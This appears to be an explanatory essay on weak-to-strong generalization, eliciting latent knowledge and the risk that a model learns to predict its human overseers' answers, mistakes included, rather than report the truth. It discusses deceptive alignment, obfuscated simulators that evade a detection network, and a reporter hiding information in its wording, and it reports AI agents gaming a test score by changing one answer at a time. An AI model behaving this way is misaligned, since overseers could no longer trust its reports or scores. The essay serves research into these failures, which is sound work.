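# Why a Superhuman Model May Copy Its Human Overseers More Easily Than Today's Models Copy Weak Ones

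## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trains on a less capable model's answers, including the wrong ones, and becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. Researchers study it mostly because AI developers may one day have to train systems on tasks that no person can judge. They can't test that situation yet, so they use a small model in place of the person and a large model in place of the future system. The first such experiments gave encouraging results, but the researchers who ran them also gave a reason to discount those results: a future model may copy a person's mistakes far more easily than a large model copies a small model's. How much to discount the results depends on what language models learn and from whom they learn it.

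Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. They adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds to an input) so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Nobody marks which sentences are true. Where writers commonly get a fact wrong, predicting the text well means predicting the error. The resulting base model continues text fluently but doesn't readily follow instructions.

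Fine-tuning comes next and takes far less data. Developers train the pretrained model on examples of a particular task, each labeled with the answer they want. The best-known version for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one, and a separate reward model learns to predict their picks. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

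All of this depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, a human reviewer may have no reliable way to tell whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to run. The reviewer can still assign labels, but many will be wrong. The errors will be systematic, falling on the questions that people find hard and often in the same direction.

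*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed a way to use existing models to study what a very capable model learns from such labels. It put a small language model in the human's place and described two possible outcomes. The large model might learn to reproduce the small model's answers, including the errors, since it is trained to match them. Or the labels might serve as a hint about which task to do. A large pretrained model may already have most of what it needs to answer the questions correctly, in which case even sloppy labels could be enough to point it to the right skill.

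### The experiment

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family. These models share an architecture and a pretraining dataset, but their pretraining compute differs by up to a factor of ten million. The study covered three kinds of task. The first used 22 standard language datasets, including science questions, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and ethical judgments, all converted to yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, where the model has to name the best move. The third was reward modelling on the data behind ChatGPT, where the model has to predict which of two responses a human labeller preferred.

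1. Make the weak supervisor. The team split the dataset in half and fine-tuned a small model on the first half, using the correct labels. The supervisor is weak because it is small. Nobody sabotaged its training.
2. Produce the weak labels. The small model answered the questions in the second half, which it had not seen. Its answers, recorded as probabilities of yes or no, became the labels.
3. Train the strong student. The team fine-tuned a large model on the second half with these weak labels and no access to the correct ones. They even chose the moment to stop training by checking the student against further weak labels, because a person supervising a superhuman model would have no answer key to check against.
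4. Train the strong ceiling. Another copy of the large model got the correct labels. Its score stands for what the large model can do on the task with good supervision.

All three models then took a test for which the experimenters did have the answers. To put the outcome on a common scale, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

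If the supervisor gets 70% of the test right, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5, or 50%. PGR is 1 if the student matches the ceiling, 0 if it matches the supervisor, and negative if it does worse than the supervisor.

In this example, the supervisor gets 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. A student that learned to predict the supervisor perfectly would get the same 30 wrong and have a PGR of 0. Because each question has only two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is right. The simplest way to reach 80% is therefore to keep the supervisor's 70 correct answers and disagree on 10 of its 30 mistakes. The student raises its PGR by disagreeing with its training labels where they are wrong.

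Training on weak labels pushes the student to copy the weak model, errors included. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, the student should end up imitating the weak model perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. EleutherAI, a research group that later repeated the experiment on openly available models, describes the student's improvement over the weak model as the effect of a kind of Bayesian prior. The data favour the weak model's habits over the truth, but the pretrained student starts with a bias towards the truth that is too strong for a limited amount of data to overcome. On that reading, the result depends heavily on a pretrained model's biases before fine-tuning.

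### What the students recovered

With naive fine-tuning (plain training on the weak labels), students almost always beat their supervisors. On the 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was far smaller than the student, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. Larger students did better on these tasks, which was encouraging because the worry is about students much larger than any in the study.

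Results on chess were mixed. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, a bigger student recovered a smaller share of the gap. Results on reward modelling were poor, with students usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to how companies train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded from their results that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

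They also tried to improve on naive training, and the most successful addition on language tasks was a confidence loss, an extra term that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction even when it contradicts the weak label. In effect, the student trains on a blend of the supervisor's answer and its own current answer rounded to a firm yes or no. For the largest students, the weight on their own answer rose to three quarters. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method hurt performance in some other settings, and OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's summary for a general audience, reports that it did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

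Those results came from models that are now far out of date, but the basic effect has held up. EleutherAI had the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 25 datasets. Every model was already near perfect on four of them, and the student beat its supervisor on the other 21. The confidence loss did less well in this replication. It improved results on 16 of the 21, which is weak evidence of a real benefit at that scale.

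The size of the effect is less certain. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes tests on text unlike the training data, where naive fine-tuning recovered about 11% of the gap for a pair of Llama models and about 30% for a pair of Qwen models. In the Llama test, the supervisor's accuracy was 68.2%, the student's 68.6% and the ceiling 72.2%, so the student gained less than half a percentage point. A method called RAVEN, which uses three weak models, recovered about 75% and 86% of the gap on the same two tests.

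Reward models remain a problem. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, then tested them on the preference dataset used for training and on others of the same general kind. Gains on the training dataset often shrank or vanished on the others. One student, trained with the confidence loss, had a PGR of 1,537.5% on the dataset it was trained on and negative transfer to another. The first figure is a reason to doubt PGR as much as the method, because a value that high almost certainly means that the supervisor and the ceiling had nearly the same accuracy, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. Where that gap is small, the raw accuracies are a better guide.

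The highest recent score comes from an Anthropic project that Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97.

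I'd be careful with that number, and so are the people who published it.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test set. Some also gamed the scoring, for instance by changing one answer at a time to see whether the score rose. As a check, the team tested methods on new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which is within the noise.

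Some methods close nearly the whole gap in one setting and have no measurable effect in another. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) summarizes the literature as showing that weak supervision typically recovers only part of the gap.

### Imitation saliency

In all these experiments, including the one that produced the 0.97, the weak supervisor is a small neural network. Burns and colleagues saw a problem with this from the start and called it imitation saliency. Saliency means, roughly, how little training a pretrained model needs before it computes a given function of its input. A function can be salient because it tracks the truth or what some familiar kind of author would write.

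In their paper's description of the method, they write that future superhuman models will probably have salient representations of human behaviour, whereas the strong models in the experiment may never have learned the features needed to imitate a weak model. Copying the supervisor may therefore be easier to avoid in the experiment than it will be later. They add that small models and people may make different types of error.

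According to the paper's closing discussion, future models will probably be "very good at predicting what humans will think and say", particularly if developers keep pretraining them on human data. If developers naively train such a model on human labels, it might just give the answers a human would give, even when it has better ones. Earlier theoretical work called this outcome the human simulator. The experiment captures the danger only in part, because no one pretrained the strong students to imitate small models, and the larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than the smaller ones did. The paper concludes that this "may inflate generalization performance today."

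"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" lists pretraining leakage as a second concern alongside imitation saliency. The pretraining text probably contained material close to many of the test questions, with good human answers, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to draw out. That too would make the results look better than they should, but by making the truth more accessible to the student, whereas imitation saliency concerns how accessible the supervisor's mistakes are.

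Spelled out as an argument, imitation saliency has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretrained models predict human answers well.
2. They predict a small network's answers badly.
3. The easier a supervisor is to imitate, the less the student improves on it.
4. So experiments with small-model supervisors overstate what human supervision will achieve.

Burns and colleagues don't present the argument as a list, and they write "may" or "likely" where the list makes flat assertions. The first two premises are both needed because the argument depends on a difference between the two kinds of supervisor. If large models could predict small networks as well as they predict people, the experiments would already show the problem at full strength, and there would be no reason to discount their results. The third premise connects ease of imitation to PGR. The paper supports it with some early experiments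 on artificial supervisors, in which students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to copy.

In the first two premises, "answers" has to mean mainly wrong answers. When the supervisor is right, a student that copies it gives the same answer as one that works out the truth, so the ability to predict correct human answers does no harm. The harm comes from copying the supervisor's mistakes, so the quantity to watch is error agreement, the share of those mistakes on which the student gives the same wrong answer.

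In the earlier example, the supervisor was right 70% of the time and the ceiling was 90%. The student that reached 80% copied 20 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes, an error agreement of about 67%. Suppose the supervisor is instead a person who is also right 70% of the time, and the ceiling stays the same. If the student finds this person's mistakes easier to predict and copies 26 of the 30, it scores 74%, and PGR falls from 0.5 to 0.2. These invented figures show how two equally accurate supervisors can produce quite different students. The difference is a matter of degree, since the second student still beats its supervisor, but by less. On a task that people can't judge, nobody could measure the shortfall, because computing PGR requires an answer key.

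## Telling the truth or predicting the human's answer

Training on human labels can't rule out a model that gives the answer a person would give, even when it has a better one, because honest answers and predicted human answers may fit the labels equally well.

Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), named both behaviours in a series of 2021 posts. Under the intended policy, the model honestly reports what it has worked out about the world. Under the instrumental policy, it gives whatever answer will score well in training. If people supply the training answers, that means predicting what a person would say. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano worried about cases where predicting people is easier to learn than honesty.

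Suppose a developer trains an AI to trade shares and to answer questions about the companies. The training questions are all ones that people can answer reliably, so the honest answer and the human answer are the same. Later the AI buys a stock because it has inferred from many small clues that a merger is coming. A person with the same data would not notice anything. If the developer asks whether a merger is likely, an honest model answers yes, while a model that predicts the human's answer answers no.

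### A vault, a diamond and a camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked through the problem with a toy example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI runs a vault that guards a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't follow most of what the AI might do with them. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record next. A search procedure tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people.

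The video may look good because the diamond is safe, or because a thief has taken the diamond and left a picture of it in front of the lens. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. Information that a model uses but doesn't output, like this, is called latent knowledge.

To extract this information, the developers attach a reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on scenarios in which a much weaker AI operates the vault. People can follow everything this AI does, and its sensor tampering is clumsy enough for anyone to notice, so all the human labels are correct.

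Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. To define these precisely, they assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has one for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". One reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's points and sets the human's variable to match. The other, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

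Another of Christiano's 2021 posts, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, gives a formula for the answer of an idealized human:

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\ P(s\mid O(s)=\omega)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\omega$ is what the person observes, $s$ is a possible course of events, and $O(s)$ is what the person would observe if $s$ happened. The person works out how probable each course of events is given the observations, then answers from those probabilities. The actual events affect the answer only through $\omega$. If an uneventful night and a flawless theft look the same to the person, the formula gives the same answer for both, and so does any reporter that computes the formula.

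Asked whether the diamond is in the room, the reporters answer as follows:

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind an undetectable fake image | No | Yes | No |

Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, which here measures disagreement with the human labels. Both reporters match every label in the training data, so both have a loss of zero and the data don't favour either one. If training produces the human simulator, the developers still have a search procedure that favours tampering whenever tampering would fool them.

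All of this assumes perfect labels. When people make labelling mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than a truthful model does, because it reproduces the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, but weak-to-strong experiments depend on them. In those experiments, the student's initial bias towards the truth has to outweigh the simulator's better fit.

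### Which behaviour is easier to learn

If a model's main task requires it to predict people, a reporter can reuse that ability to become a human simulator. The model may not have a similar ability to translate its internal variables into human terms, because the predictor never had to do so. Training may therefore have to build the whole mapping.

That mapping could be long. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that works in low-level physics and a reporter that has to tell how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the reporter's job is fairly easy. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the reporter has to translate those into people, and each layer adds to the work. The size of a human simulator depends instead on how complicated the human's picture of the world is, no matter how strange the predictor's is.

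Many people have the opposite intuition, because "answer as well as you can" sounds much simpler than "work out what a person would say, and go wrong where they would go wrong". Christiano and colleagues take this intuition seriously and give two reasons for it. A translator needs to find each human concept in the predictor, but it doesn't need a model of how all the concepts relate to one another or how a person reasons with them. It can also use what the predictor has already computed, whereas a human simulator has to run through a person's reasoning to answer even a simple question.

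For a network that starts out knowing nothing about people, telling the truth about a diamond is probably easier to learn than predicting what a human would say about it, because prediction also requires a model of the human. But fine-tuning only has to add what the network lacks. A model pretrained on human text already has much of the ability to predict people, so fine-tuning may only have to connect that ability to the questions.

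The same correction also helps the translator, though. A language model learns its concepts from human writing. If they mostly match ours, the translation is short, and the model may already have learned it in pretraining. Christiano and colleagues thought this possible, but they also thought language models might do some of their reasoning in ways that have no short explanation, and do more of it that way as they surpass human ability. The argument from reuse is therefore strongest on questions where the model knows things that people don't, which are also the questions where people would most need an honest answer. Both sides still use "easier to learn" loosely, without a measure of how hard each behaviour is to learn.

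### Trying to make honesty the cheaper option

ARC looked for a training method that would produce the direct translator regardless of how the predictor worked internally. Its researchers used a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show that the method would fail on a real model.

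One way to get better labels is to have one person operate the vault, try to fool another, and then label the result, since the operator knows what really happened. A reporter that simulated the observer would get these cases wrong. But training could produce a reporter that simulates a more careful human who checks for every trick a person might think of. This reporter would fit all the labels and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach the labellers more physics, but a reporter that simulates them would still miss any attack that exploits something they haven't learned.

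Beth Barnes described a more ambitious plan in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a 2021 post based on work with Christiano. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. A network might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of the picture mean "husky", and then fail on huskies standing on grass. Barnes proposed searching for written instructions that explain the labels and that people find plausible. People would favour a rule about large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs, and they could then use it to label the new photographs. Christiano and colleagues objected that the best available model of the vault may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. A person could then use the model to predict the video and still not know how to answer whether the diamond is in the vault.

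Other proposals keep the labels and add a penalty for some feature that the human simulator ought to have.

A penalty on complexity should favour a translator only while the translator is simpler than a human simulator. As the physics example shows, translation becomes more complicated as the predictor grows, but simulating a person does not, so beyond some point the penalty favours the human simulator.

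Penalizing computation time gives the translator a better chance because it can reuse work the predictor has already done. The method fails if the training questions require so little reasoning from a person that a model can simulate it quickly. Christiano and colleagues found this method more promising than the proposals they had considered before it, and they could not rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset would give the translator a lasting advantage.

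The predictor usually computes that the diamond is gone before it computes what the camera will show. A penalty for using results from late in the computation should therefore hurt a reporter that relies on the finished video. As a counterexample, Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe, possibly before it computes whether the robber takes it. A reporter that stops at the first sufficient clue answers that the diamond is there.

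**Working with many predictors.** A translator is specific to one predictor. If it detects the diamond by comparing the 38th variable with the 187th, it will produce gibberish when attached to a predictor that stores the information elsewhere. A human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that outputs video in the same form. Developers could therefore penalize reporters for working with many predictors. But a human simulator can escape the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and outputting nonsense if it isn't, so that it too works with only one. The check needs a stored description of the predictor, which takes little space if the predictor is, for example, an enormous simulation governed by a few physical laws.

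A human might check for inconsistency by comparing the reporter's answers about two nearly identical scenarios, with the tampering visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible case looks suspicious. To pass such checks, a dishonest reporter has to keep its answers consistent across many scenarios, which takes more computation. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating would always exist, but they called their argument "very far from watertight".

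Christiano also considered keeping the model ignorant of people, so that it couldn't predict them and would answer honestly instead. He doubted this would work, because information would leak and safety would depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He also argues in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* that the training answers themselves contain enough information to infer how people see the world. For a language model, the proposal is close to a contradiction, because developers would have to remove the human writing from which it learned nearly everything.

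In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Its *ELK prize results* groups the entries by the counterexamples that defeat them. Several entries proposed another way to keep the reporter from modelling minds. Developers would train a second network to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and penalize the reporter if the second network succeeded.

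The counterexample is an obfuscated human simulator. Obfuscation can scramble a program so that it still gives the right outputs but its parts are hard to adapt for another purpose. A scrambled human simulator answers every question just as a plain one does, but the second network learns little from its internals. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, the scrambled version can take less too. This penalty would push training toward scrambled simulators, a tendency that ordinary training doesn't obviously have.

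Another group of entries would reward reporters for varied answers. An honest reporter distinguishes a safe diamond from a hidden theft, and a human simulator doesn't, so honest answers should vary more. A dishonest reporter can match this by choosing at random among the stories that fit the video. Some entries would exclude random answers by requiring the reporter's output to help a second AI with some task. But a dishonest reporter could meet this requirement by hiding useful information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

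The prize entry closest to how companies develop models is a sequence of reporters. Developers would start with a predictor so simple that honest translation is the easiest way to answer, then update the reporter in small steps as the predictor improves. The Alignment Research Center notes that this resembles a common view among machine learning researchers that a system that learns honesty early will stay honest because dishonesty would take a larger change. The plan fails if the predictor begins to represent the world in a fundamentally different way. An honest reporter would then have to learn an entirely new translation, and adding a human simulator for that part could be easier. The resulting reporter would likely translate some of the predictor's knowledge honestly and predict the human's answer for the rest.

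Many of these counterexamples start from a world in which simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, and they show that the proposed penalty doesn't reverse that order. This is a fair way to test for a guarantee, but it gives no evidence that the starting assumption is true of real models. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### A proof about feedback on behaviour

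*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states part of this argument mathematically. It represents training as a causal influence diagram, a graph of variables, including the AI's answer and its reward, and the causal links between them. The reward depends on whether the AI's answer matches an evaluator's best guess. An AI that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, which is like a human simulator except that the evaluator need not be a person.

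A truthful answer is correct, while an honest answer is the one that the AI's own model of the world makes most probable. A football referee who believes a mistaken linesman and repeats the wrong call can be honest without being truthful. If an AI is capable enough and its observations settle the question, its honest answer is also the true one, so rewarding truth would also reward honesty. But evaluators can reward only what looks true to them.

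Their impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. Take an AI that labels computer code as correct or faulty. A human engineer judges every training example correctly but would miss certain subtle faults. Let $D$ be the AI's answer, $y^*$ the most probable truth given what the AI observes, and $E$ the engineer's answer. Two possible goals are:

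$$U=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D=y^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \tilde U=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D=E\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

During training $E$ and $y^*$ always agree, so an AI that pursues $\tilde U$ everywhere gets a perfect score. When it meets a fault that the engineer would miss, $E$ and $y^*$ differ, and the AI gives the engineer's answer, $E$. If the training method does not favour any one of the AIs with perfect scores, it may produce an evaluation simulator.

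The theorem applies only if the training method is indifferent, which Friedl and colleagues define as meaning that, as far as the developers know, it might produce either an honest model or a simulator. Real training isn't neutral, because a pretrained network's biases make some functions far easier to find than others. The theorem shows that a perfect record on the training questions can't certify honesty. It doesn't give the probability of ending up with a simulator, and the word "impossibility" in the paper's title is too strong for this result. The theorem also wouldn't apply to a method that looked inside the model, provided that what it found there favoured honest models. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability tools as a source of feedback.

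A companion theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes in training. If the mistakes are learnable, every "robustly capable" AI is dishonest. A mistake is learnable when, given what the AI observes, the most likely true answer differs from the evaluator's most likely judgment. Such mistakes are systematic rather than random. If engineers wrongly pass 30% of faulty programs at random, their most likely verdict on any particular faulty program is still "faulty", so the honest answer is still the most likely to be rewarded. But if they catch most faults and nearly always pass programs with one recognizable kind of timing error, the wrong answer is the most likely to be rewarded for those programs, and a capable AI will learn to give it.

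"Robustly capable" is also a demanding condition, because the AI's behaviour must be the best possible for the reward it trains on. The students in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments did not meet this condition, since they disagreed with some of their supervisors' mistakes. On this account, training a student to come closer to the ideal would make it copy more of its supervisor's predictable errors.

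Both theorems assume that every question refers unambiguously to a variable, that the AI and its developers share the same set of variables, and that the AI isn't mistaken about what it observes. Sharing variables removes the difficulty of finding a diamond in a physics simulation, so the problem arises even when translation is trivial. The theorem about learnable mistakes is more restricted. It holds for almost all diagrams with a single decision and a single reward in which the AI's answer affects only the reward and the best behaviour depends on what the world is like. Its proof also uses an earlier result that requires the AI's observations to determine the true answer. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, which they acknowledge is too optimistic.

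### Flattery, scheming and role-play

A human simulator is easy to confuse with a sycophantic model, because both give answers they could have improved on. A sycophantic model adjusts its answers to the person it is talking to, agreeing with one user that a poem is wonderful and with another that the same poem is dreadful. A human simulator predicts what the kind of person who supplied the training labels would say, so it can give the same wrong answer to every user, including one who has expressed no opinion or who holds the opposite view. The two behaviours overlap when the labellers rewarded agreement, and Christiano's shorthand for the instrumental policy, "tell humans what they want to hear", adds to the confusion.

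Planned deception requires more of a model than predicting the human's answer does. A deceptively aligned model has its own goal and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later, which requires understanding something about how its training works. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano describes the instrumental policy as very similar to deceptive alignment but expects simple forms of it to appear much earlier, because a model can learn to give the answers people would approve of without any long-term plan. A human simulator may behave the same way whether or not it detects a test, so looking for models that change their behavior during tests may miss it.

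Playing a character differs from simulating a human overseer because the user has asked for the character's answer. A user who asks for a medieval physician's opinion on the plague should get a wrong answer about its cause, and the same model can give the modern explanation when asked for it. A human simulator gives the human's answer when the user asks for the truth. The underlying skill may well be the same, since both depend on predicting what a certain kind of person would say.

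Christiano believed that the instrumental policy would eventually be a severe problem, but he didn't think it would "come up for existing systems like GPT-3", the language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. He expected those systems to fail first in a more ordinary way, by not applying what they had learned to a new kind of question. His prediction covered only that generation of models, so finding no human simulators among them would not have surprised him and would offer little reassurance about later models.

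Christiano proposed an experiment that could begin right away. Researchers would take a model that has read a lot of English and French but few translations, and train it to answer English questions about the grammar of French sentences and the meaning of French words. People can check those answers with a textbook and a dictionary. The researchers would then ask about tone, such as whether the writer sounds angry or sad. The model already uses tone to predict the next word, so the experiment tests whether it will report something it evidently uses, and bilingual speakers can mark the answers. Christiano guessed that training on grammar and word meaning alone wouldn't be enough. He thought success was more likely if people also rewarded answers about tone for being plausible, which would leave models that either told the truth or bluffed well. He put the chance of a strong positive result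 at about 50%.

His main reservation was that honest answers to questions about French, unlike convincing bluffs, resemble the text a model is pretrained on. A model might therefore do well because people had already written such answers down, and no such text would exist for questions that no human can answer. He suggested repeating the experiment with a system that plays StarCraft, a strategy video game, but has not been trained on any text about it.

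## What makes one behaviour easier to learn than another

The dispute over human simulators and imitation saliency both depend on which behaviour is "easier to learn". Burns and colleagues measured salience in several ways and listed "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among their open problems. The choice of definition matters because the obvious candidates can rank the same two behaviours differently.

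### Three measures of salience

**Description length.** Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on it, when the program can use a pretrained model for free:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P):\ \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

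Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is a program with access to them. The program might contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all of which count towards its length. The pretrained model doesn't count. A task is salient in this sense if a short program is enough to reach the target score.

No method is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the shortest ones they found. The pretrained models they tested initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on a standard set of grade-school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, a little over half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the skill.

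The best scores took much longer programs, about 5 million bits for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. After post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference. The post-training data included training problems for this benchmark, which may account for part of the drop in program length. Still, a pretrained model can have a skill that takes a lot of information to bring out, and later training can make that skill take much less.

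The definition also applies to tasks other than answering correctly. If the score is the share of a supervisor's labels that the program matches, the same formula gives the complexity of a supervisor simulator.

**Number of examples.** Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, connect description length to the number of examples through a method called prequential coding. Suppose you want to send a friend a list of labels, and you both have the questions and identical copies of an untrained learner. Before you send each label, both copies predict it from the labels already sent. If the learner gave the actual label a probability of $p$, sending it costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so surprising labels are expensive. Labels cost a lot at first and less as the learner improves. The extra bits spent before the learner settles down are an estimate of the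 description length of what it has learned:

$$L \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{p_N(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_i(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its label, $p_i$ the learner's prediction at that point and $p_N$ the prediction of the final learner. By this measure, a behaviour is simple for a learner that learns it from few examples. Pretraining changes the learner, so it changes which behaviours are simple.

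**Linear readability.** A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a question. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total is above a cut-off. If a probe does well, the activations already contain the information it needs in a form that takes almost no further computation to use.

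These measures can disagree. Suppose a model's activations record whether a review is positive and whether it is about a film, each along its own direction. The task is to say yes when exactly one of these is true. This task has a short description, but a linear probe on those activations fails, because no weighted sum with a single cut-off gets more than three of the four combinations right. Suppose instead that the right answer depends on an arbitrarily weighted sum of thousands of activations. A linear probe could compute the answer perfectly, but it would need many examples to learn the weights, and a description would have to list them.

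A behaviour with a short description can still take many examples to learn. For instance, a supervisor might answer wrongly whenever the question has an odd number of letters. That rule describes the mistakes completely, but gradient descent has trouble finding it because a nearly correct letter count predicts the mistakes no better than guessing.

Real models show signs of the same disagreement. Burns and colleagues found that, for the largest models, putting five worked examples in the prompt was competitive with full fine-tuning on many tasks. But linear probes trained on correct labels did clearly worse than fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only a model's output layer, which is close to fitting a linear probe, and got programs that were neither short nor accurate.

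Another weakness of probes is that they may find information the model does not use. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) compares models trained to recognise an author's style. Probes could read features such as word length and punctuation equally well in all of them, even though the models' performance differed by a factor of four.

For imitation saliency, the number of examples needed is the most direct measure of how easy a behaviour is to learn, because the danger is that a student will learn to copy its supervisor from the labels it gets. Description length can be used to estimate how many labels that takes.

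### How many labels it takes to learn imitation

In EleutherAI's Bayesian reading, what the student learns depends on how the evidence in the labels compares with its initial bias towards the truth. With yes-or-no labels and two candidate rules, a short calculation shows when the evidence outweighs the bias.

Under the truthful rule, the student works out the correct answer and expects the label to match it except in a fraction $e$ of cases, the supervisor's error rate. Under the simulator rule, the student predicts the supervisor's answer directly and is wrong in a fraction $d$ of cases. The truthful rule therefore gives the correct answer a probability of $1-e$ and the wrong one a probability of $e$. Its average cost per label in bits is the binary entropy of $e$:

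$$H(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

The simulator's average cost is $H(d)$, so after $n$ labels the simulator has saved about $n(H(e)-H(d))$ bits. But suppose the simulator takes $C$ more bits to describe, given the pretrained weights. A learner that prefers simple rules can express this by halving a rule's initial probability for every extra bit, which makes the starting odds $2^C$ to 1 in favour of the truthful rule. Bayes' rule combines the two:

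$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{simulator}\mid\text{labels})}{P(\text{truthful}\mid\text{labels})}\approx n\,\big(H(e)-H(d)\big)-C$$

The simulator wins once $n(H(e)-H(d))$ exceeds $C$.

If the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time and the simulator mispredicts 5% of the supervisor's answers, then $H(0.2)$ is about 0.722 and $H(0.05)$ is about 0.286, so encoding each label takes about 0.436 fewer bits with the simulator. A simulator that takes 10,000 extra bits to describe therefore gives the shorter total description after about 23,000 labels, and one that takes 100 extra bits does so after about 230.

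Those costs are illustrative, since nobody has measured $C$ for a real supervisor. The same goes for the values of $d$ in this table, which keeps the supervisor's error rate at 20%:

| Simulator's error rate ($d$) | Bits gained per label | Labels needed if $C$ = 100 | Labels needed if $C$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.436 | 230 | 23,000 |
| 15% | 0.112 | 890 | 89,000 |
| 19% | 0.020 | 4,900 | 490,000 |
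| 20% | 0 | never | never |

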